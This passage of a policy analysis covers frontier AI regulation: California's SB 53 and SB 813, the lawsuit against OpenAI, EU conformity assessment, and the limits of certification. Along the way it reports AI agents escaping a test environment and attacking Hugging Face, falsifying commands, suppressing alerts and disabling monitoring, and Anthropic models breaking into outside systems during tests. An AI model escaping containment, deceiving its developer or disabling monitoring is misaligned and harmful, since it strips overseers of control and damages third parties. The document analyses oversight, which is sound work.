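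With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. A system card meets this requirement. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the full version for five years. By contrast, when METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in the summer, they couldn't independently disclose that OpenAI had made redactions.

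SB 53 also covers internal deployment. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential, and they can arrive after an incident is over. The first recorded break-in attempt by an OpenAI agent in May and the end of the Hugging Face attack were 66 days apart, so the whole episode could have fallen between two reports.

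Developers must separately report any "critical safety incident". The law defines four kinds, and it isn't clear that the Hugging Face attack was one of them:

| Kind of incident | Did the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | No known harm on that scale |
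| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth kind excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. That exclusion probably wouldn't apply, since ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception. METR found falsified commands in some transcripts, but a lawyer could dispute whether the agents were trying to mislead OpenAI and whether the deception showed a materially higher risk. Otherwise, the definition doesn't cover an agent that breaks into another company and does ordinary damage there.

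The deadline can also be disputed because it runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August. If the agents' earlier misuse of the package server had counted as an incident, and the alert of 27 June as its discovery, OpenAI would have had to report it by 12 July, while the attack was under way.

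Whistleblower protection has a similar gap. A developer may not retaliate against a safety employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. If the employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR, would probably need another legal basis for a complaint about his dismissal.

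The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. Only the attorney general can sue to collect a fine. Smaller frontier developers must also publish some facts about their models, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53's penalty clause doesn't cover these developers.

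Earlier drafts of the law were stricter. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. They also removed the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will send the legislature recommended changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027.

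### Official auditors, but no compulsory audits

California returned to AI auditing a year later, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates official "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The registry has standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating these organisations. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and can reach conclusions free of the assessed company's control. The agency must also set out how it will suspend or remove organisations for reasons such as misrepresentation, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity. This gives California a public body that can remove a bad evaluator,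 which voluntary evaluation lacks.

SB 813 keeps the usual financial arrangement, in which the assessed company may choose its own verifier and pay it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The pollution trial in Gujarat gives some reason to doubt that this condition is enough. The law doesn't require random assignment of verifiers or re-checks, although the agency could include some form of re-checking in its rules.

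SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating an AI system. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit under the recognised standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. A developer therefore has more reason to pay for an audit if it thinks a lawsuit is likely.

If the agency meets its deadline and designates its first verifier in early 2028, that organisation's first annual report can't come before early 2029.

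### Who can stop a release?

None of the laws in the table requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Four kinds of decision-maker can still keep a model from reaching users or withdraw it after release.

The European Commission has the clearest legal power. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses. But the Commission acts on models that a company is placing or has placed on the European market, and it has to build a case first, so its power is closer to ordering a product recall than to licensing a medicine.

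American courts can issue injunctions, which order a party to do something or stop doing it. California is asking for injunctions against OpenAI. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further and asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a judge granted such a request, the order would impose a condition that no American legislature has imposed.

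In June 2026, the federal government also kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from users, the most drastic government intervention of the year. It can't have acted under any of the frontier safety laws in the table, since those are all state or European laws.

That leaves the developer, which makes nearly every such decision. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it was applying its own standard.

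California's SB 1047, a stronger bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* (2025) reports that critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, and SB 53 left it out. The technical objection is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers, and weaker for agents running in the developer's own data centre. After the incidents of 2026, Newsom signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

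### The voluntary side

Much government testing depends on the developer's consent. CAISI, the US testing centre, extended its testing agreements in May 2026, and by June it was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The agreements let the government learn about a model before the public can use it, but they give CAISI no power to block its release.

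The United Kingdom is in much the same position. It has no statute for frontier models, and AISI tests them by arrangement with developers.

The White House Accord of September 2026 covers more companies but is also voluntary. It is a "joint commitment" and "statement of principles", according to CBS News. The six signatories promise "robust internal controls" in addition to their pledge on outside auditors.

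Even a voluntary promise can have legal consequences if it is misleading. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Consumer protection law also prohibits companies from deceiving the public, and California is relying on that law in its case against OpenAI.

### Enforcement so far

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and has begun by requesting information. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI developers, including OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) describes a group of 15 states pressing OpenAI for answers about the Hugging Face breach.

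California has gone furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed information from OpenAI at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court.

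International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. One alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Both rest on general laws much older than SB 53.

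No court has ruled on any of the allegations, and the evidence for them varies:

| The state alleges that | What else is known |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI has confirmed it, and METR's investigators reconstructed the attack from the agents' own records |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times | OpenAI reported the number itself; it doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks |
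| OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped | OpenAI's own report describes missed warnings in May and June; that anyone knowingly ignored them is unproven |
| The attack was "entirely foreseeable" | Disputed; OpenAI knew that its models were capable hackers but believed its sandbox worked |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | Unproven; OpenAI points to the detailed reports it has published since the attack |
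| OpenAI obstructed the state's inquiry | Unproven; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |

The fifth allegation may be the easiest for the state to test. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitoring software wasn't running on the evaluations that led to the breach. The state would still have to show exactly what OpenAI promised, when, and that the promise covered those tests.

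The nuisance claim is more unusual. The state argues that the danger unsafe tests pose to companies, public bodies and ordinary internet users outweighs the tests' value to society. It is objecting to tests without adequate containment, and a test can be monitored and still be useful. That weakens one reply OpenAI could make, that the tests exist to find dangerous abilities before criminals can use them, so stopping them would also put the public at risk.

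OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The incidents during Anthropic's and AISI's tests partly support him because they show that containment is a common problem. That bears on whether OpenAI fell below the industry's normal standard, but the incidents aren't evidence against the claim that it misled people.

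The complaint also covers events after the attack. According to the Associated Press, it cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If that is right, the problem wasn't limited to tests with the safeguards switched off.

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. The two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, roughly the price of a single limited audit, if the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, and $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled users. The state also asks the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. An order to change its testing could matter more to the public than the fine.

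### The case for "trust but verify"

SB 53 puts into law an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls "trust but verify". Newsom commissioned the report after vetoing SB 1047. A November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and 12 others makes the fullest case for this approach.

On one view, SB 53 is partly a way of collecting information. Developers have much of the technical expertise and most of the evidence about their models, so they design the first safety practices themselves. Officials check the evidence that the companies disclose, learn which practices work and write better rules later.

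Ziosi and colleagues call the law a first step and say more should follow. California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. These decisions depend on one another. A vague framework is hard to violate, so it gives the attorney general little to enforce. A very detailed one goes out of date quickly and may reveal too much to attackers.

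Deciding which incidents must be reported poses a similar problem. Disasters are rare, so the state will learn very little if it receives reports only of those. If it asks for every failed command by every agent, its staff will be overwhelmed with alarms, as a developer's reviewers are. The Carnegie report calls for the government to get enough information about serious incidents. A clear duty to report any unauthorised access to an outside system, whatever the damage, would have covered both the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three break-ins.

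The weakest part of SB 53 is verification. The law gives no state agency the right to enter a company, test a model or interview staff, so officials depend on what developers report, what employees disclose and what the attorney general can obtain by legal demand. Legal demands may produce little, as the subpoena to OpenAI shows. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing CyberScoop, quotes the complaint's claim that the company sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. A court can compel a fuller answer, but that takes time.

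Public evidence about the law's first year is also missing. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised figures on incident reports annually from 1 January 2027. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether developers have reported many incidents or none.

Some of the Carnegie writers have a stake in the subject. Conrad Stosz works for Transluce, which would gain from more demand for evaluation. One of the others has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the California office that receives the incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. That mix makes bias towards any one side less likely, though nearly all of them have worked on the assumption that frontier models need special rules.

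California also has a conflict of interest, because it depends on revenue from the AI companies it regulates. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the boom helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. The state may therefore hesitate to slow these companies down. Bonta's lawsuit shows that it can still act against one of them, but enforcement of SB 53 depends on a single office's willingness to sue.

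### Should Washington replace the state laws?

Opponents of state rules argue that requirements that differ from state to state would burden developers without making anyone safer. The Trump administration has used this argument against state laws. A December 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast reports that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected and that the effort stalled in the courts.

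The objection has some merit, since a developer that has an incident in 2027 may have to report it to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, under definitions that might differ. But it can build one process around the shortest deadline. California has also tried to reduce duplication. SB 53 lets the state's emergency office accept reporting under an equivalent or stricter federal rule, and SB 813 directs officials to accept, where practicable, audits a company has already had done for similar purposes. So far, the state laws are similar enough that the extra cost is probably modest, but it would grow if several states required separate audits.

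The main federal proposal began as a 269-page draft published on 4 June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models for three years while leaving them free to regulate how people use them. In return, large developers would have faced stricter duties than any state imposes:

- Licensed independent auditors would check every six months whether the company followed its safety plan, with full access to its records, staff and systems.
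- Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. A company that broke the law for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.
- CAISI would gain a basis in law and $300 million over three years.

These audits would worsen the shortage of evaluators. Five developers would need ten audits a year in total. If each audit took as much work as Apollo's current project at OpenAI, the ten would occupy 20 people full time.

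Obernolte and Trahan have since divided the draft into separate bills. The rules for catastrophic risk are in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its duties vary with the developer's size and include model cards, risk frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee as of mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the separate bills could be combined for a vote in December.

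Trahan's office says the package, which combines the freeze with federal duties, would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If Congress passed both parts and kept the audits, developers would face one set of rules and a stronger outside check than they do now. If it passed only the freeze, it could suspend the state duties with nothing to replace them. In the June draft, both the freeze and the audit requirement would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, so the states might have to start again in 2029 or 2030, with models far more capable than the ones they wrote their present laws for.

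Supporters of state action doubt that Congress will pass anything soon. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who wants Obernolte's legislation to pass, told Saxena in September that he hadn't seen a serious AI bill reach the House floor. He thinks disclosure and outside audits could move fastest because large developers and safety advocates already support them.

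## Why is there no safety certificate for a frontier model?

The audits that Congress is considering would check whether a developer follows its own safety plan. A product certificate goes further: it states that the product itself meets a standard. Supporters of AI certification often point to aircraft, which can't carry paying passengers without a certificate. In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, similar to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

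### What makes an aircraft certifiable?

The FAA issues a "type certificate" for an aircraft after the maker shows that the design meets the regulations. Five conditions make this possible, and a frontier model doesn't yet fully meet any of them.

| Condition | Passenger aircraft | Frontier model in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A written standard | Regulations; for example, the structure must withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service | Mostly the developer's own danger thresholds |
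| A repeatable test tied to harm | Engineers load the structure to that level; volunteers leave a full cabin within 90 seconds, using half the exits | Results vary with the tools, the budget and whether the model recognises the test |
| A product that stays the same | Each aircraft must match the approved design, and significant changes need approval | The model and its surroundings can change within days |
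| An accredited certifier | The FAA, or people it authorises | None; California may designate its first official verifiers in 2028 |
| A consequence for error | The FAA can ground every aircraft of that type | The developer may lose customers; an evaluator has no licence to lose |

The evacuation test measures something closely related to harm, because people who survive a crash can die in the fire that follows if they don't get out in time. A developer can count how many hacking tasks its model completes, but nobody knows how much a higher count would increase real attacks.

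Aviation regulators also look at how the maker developed an aircraft's software, so the limits of testing described earlier don't rule out a certificate. The usual standard, DO-178C, requires stronger evidence when a failure would be worse, and for critical software the maker must trace the code to written requirements. Engineers can't trace a frontier model this way, because its behaviour comes from a huge set of learned numbers that don't correspond to individual requirements.

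Even a mature certification system can fail. Boeing made the flight-control system behind the two 737 MAX crashes more powerful during development, and investigators later found that the FAA had lacked complete information about the change. But the FAA still had the power to ground the aircraft after the crashes, and did so for 20 months.

### Which changes would void a certificate?

Aviation rules distinguish between minor changes, which have no appreciable effect on safety, and major ones, which need fuller approval. Engineers can usually tell which parts of an aircraft a change affects, so they can tell, for example, that a new coffee machine won't weaken the wing.

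It is much harder to tell with AI, where four things commonly change after release:

- Weights, the learned numbers inside the model, change when the developer retrains it.
- Instructions from the developer or a customer can change how the model behaves without changing its weights.
- Tools give an agent new ways to act, such as sending email or making payments.
- Safeguards change when a developer adjusts a filter, often because it blocked too many harmless requests.

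These changes also come quickly. David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks" (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026).

Suppose a certifier attests that a coding agent exceeds its permissions in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks and that its filter withstood 100 hours of expert attack. The first claim is based on 3,000 representative trials without a violation. Three weeks later, the developer gives the agent an email tool and loosens the filter, but doesn't change the model's weights.

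The claim about the filter no longer holds, because the experts attacked a different version. The claim about permissions is only partly out of date. If the agent uses email in 10% of its tasks, the old trials are still evidence about the other 90%, provided the new tool doesn't affect them. The certifier could combine 2,700 of the old trials with 300 new email trials to match the new pattern of use. If all 300 are clean, the average failure rate is again no more than about 1 in 1,000.

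But those 300 trials rule out only failure rates above 1 in 100 on email tasks. A customer who uses the agent mainly for email would need 3,000 email trials to get the original assurance. At the earlier illustrative price of $20 a run, those trials would cost $60,000. If each takes two hours and the certifier can run 20 at once, they would take 12.5 days. A developer that makes such a change every week would introduce the next one before the certifier finished.

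A certificate can also become wrong even if the developer changes nothing. Someone may publish a new way to bypass the filter, or testers may find that the model shows a dangerous ability when given a larger computing budget. Frontier models have no equivalent to the airworthiness directive, a binding order the FAA can issue to inspect or repair every affected aircraft when a flaw is found after approval.

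### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification" to deal with such changes. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the system. It would also define which changes are large enough to require a new review. If a condition stopped holding, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until auditors had looked at the change. A simpler version would expire after a fixed period.

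In the example, the claim about the filter would lapse on the day the developer loosened the filter. The claim about permissions would carry a warning until the new trials were finished. Someone would also have to confirm that the model in use is the one the auditors examined. Brundage and colleagues include this check from the second of their four AI Assurance Levels upward.

The main difficulty is deciding which changes to a model should require a new certification. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on this, and that a model's behaviour may shift subtly or gradually. Suppose a developer makes 50 changes a year, and the certificate is suspended during each review, which takes two weeks. If one change in ten needs a review, and the reviews don't overlap, the certificate is suspended for 10 weeks a year. If half of the changes need one, it is suspended for 50 weeks,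 and customers will probably ignore it. The developer would also have a reason to describe large changes as small ones.

Certifiers could avoid these gaps by reviewing each change before users get it, as aviation regulators do with major changes. But this would delay urgent repairs. If a developer discovers that people are using a model to make malware, an untested fix the same day may be safer than a certified one two weeks later. The rules would need an exception for emergencies, with a review afterwards, and someone would have to make sure that developers didn't use the exception for ordinary updates.

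### How Europe assesses high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act already requires a "conformity assessment" for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools or safety components in lifts. A company that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model needs an assessment for the tool, but the model itself doesn't need one merely because it is powerful.

The provider of a hiring tool can carry out the whole assessment itself:

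1. It checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act's requirements, which cover risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy and security.
2. It signs a declaration that the system complies and adds the CE marking, the same mark that appears on toys and electrical goods.
3. It registers the system in an EU database.
4. It monitors the system after sale. National authorities can demand the documents and order the provider to correct or withdraw the system.

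This self-assessment is enough for most uses on the Act's high-risk list. For biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, it is enough only if the provider has fully applied the relevant official standards. Otherwise a "notified body", an independent certifier authorised by a national government, must assess the system. AI in lifts and similar products goes through the checks that already apply to those products.

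The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing the technical standards at the European Commission's request, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025. Once the EU officially recognises a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Without one, the provider of a hiring tool has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is "appropriate", and an authority may later disagree. A biometric provider can't assess itself at all without the standards, so the delay means more companies have to go to notified bodies.

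In July 2026, days before many of the duties were to take effect, the EU postponed them. The duties for uses such as hiring moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay saves companies from spending money guessing what the standards will require, but it makes job applicants wait another 16 months for this protection. They still have rights under discrimination and data protection law. The delay also takes some pressure off the people writing the standards.

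Under the Act, a provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change it didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes it described in advance, such as regular retraining within certain accuracy limits, don't require a new assessment.

This suits a hiring tool, which does one job. A frontier developer could describe planned adjustments to a filter, but not abilities it doesn't yet know the next version will have. If the hiring tool runs on another company's model, an update to that model may also change how the tool behaves, even though the tool's provider has changed nothing. The provider can ask for a fixed version, but only until the model's developer retires it.

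### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

AI companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers a company's management system for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and procedures for correcting mistakes. An accredited certifier examines documents and interviews staff, normally returns every year, and renews the certificate after three years.

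A certificate for how a developer manages its models, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, is feasible because it doesn't depend on the models staying the same. A developer can replace all its models and keep the certificate if it manages the new ones by the required process. For the same reason, the certificate doesn't show that any particular model is safe. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't limit how capable a model may be at hacking or require a particular score on a safety test.

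Anthropic obtained a certificate for how it manages AI in January 2025, and in April 2026 its models began breaking into real organisations' systems during tests. The certifier did not necessarily make a mistake, because an audit of this kind can check whether a company has a way to find and correct its failures, and Anthropic did find the break-ins by searching its own records. But the certificate doesn't prove that Claude is safe or that a high-risk system complies with the AI Act.

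### A standards body modelled on FINRA

The best-known American plan would create a standard, a set of tests and a certifier together. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed it in July 2026. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms under government oversight.

The AI companies would fund the new body, but independent technical experts would make up most of its board, TechCentral reports. It would test models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and deception. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, the body would update the tests regularly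 and work with federal agencies and the national laboratories.

Trying out the tests before making them compulsory is sensible, because a bad test does less damage while it is voluntary. A month would also be much better than the four days SecureBio had with Astra.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By the end of the month, the three companies no longer planned to include government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They meant to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

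Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the name is tentative and that the original plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea of a new regulator. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

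The body would set rules for testing before release, for incident reports and for the qualifications of outside auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the body should also run tests itself, or how it would divide that work with CAISI. The companies hadn't explained how the body would enforce its rules. No launch had become public by early December.

Government oversight matters because much of FINRA's power comes from federal law. Most brokerage firms have to join, the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees its rules, and FINRA can fine firms or bar people from the industry. If an AI testing body lacked similar backing, a developer that failed a test could leave. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can survive losing one. An AI body founded by three companies might hesitate to punish a company that pays a third of its budget.

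*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. But the administration's sudden restriction of Anthropic's models in June gave developers a reason to fear a regulator that answers to the White House. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) favors independent standard-setting and auditing for AI companies. A body with legal powers and a board that the president can't easily replace would address both concerns, but it would probably need an act of Congress.

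The six companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They could therefore hire the auditor a month before they adopt the standards.

The Accord also says the companies will meet regularly to set standards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests this might protect them from claims that cooperation on safety breaks competition law. A lawsuit already accuses four developers of agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

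Britain's AISI plans to publish proposals for international standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised in November to develop common technical standards, but Google and Meta hadn't signed.

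### Is an early certificate better than none?

A certificate issued too early could make people less careful, because customers tend to notice the mark but not the conditions attached to it. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, who said outside assessments could become a "checkbox exercise". She wants clear responsibilities and a duty to fix any problems the assessors find.

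An early standard can also make a bad test hard to remove. OpenAI could stop recommending SWE-bench Pro as soon as it found that many of the tasks were broken. If a law had set a minimum score on that benchmark, developers might have had to keep meeting it until officials changed the rule.

The other worry is that large companies would write standards that suit them and that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models aren't at the frontier, which sidesteps that accusation, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*.

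But Hassabis told Axios that being tested would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". If customers come to expect the test, an exempt company could lose sales for not having passed it. 李 reports a concern that developers of open models might have little say in standards that later apply to them.

The case for starting anyway is that standards usually improve through use. Koivula and Tlaie note that Germany's boiler inspections grew into a system that now covers vehicles and medical devices. They want AI standards that define what counts as sufficient evidence, and accredited assessors to apply them. Insurers could then charge lower premiums to companies that pass, so a certificate would have financial consequences even without a new law. But Koivula and Tlaie concede that the risks from AI may be too widespread for ordinary insurance to work well.

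A safety standard improves with use only if people can see when it has failed. When an approved boiler exploded, the failure was obvious, and engineers could look for what the inspector had missed. But a certifier who wrongly approves a frontier model may not find out for years, or may never learn that the model contributed to some harm.

The argument for starting early is therefore strongest for practices that fail often and visibly, such as containing agents during tests and responding to alarms. The incidents of 2026 gave plenty of evidence about both. A certifier could run the outside checks described earlier, such as a staged escape, and repeat them every few months. The resulting certificate would be more like a laboratory's licence than an aircraft's type certificate, because it would apply to the place where a developer trains and tests its models. It would not show whether any of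 those models is safe to release.
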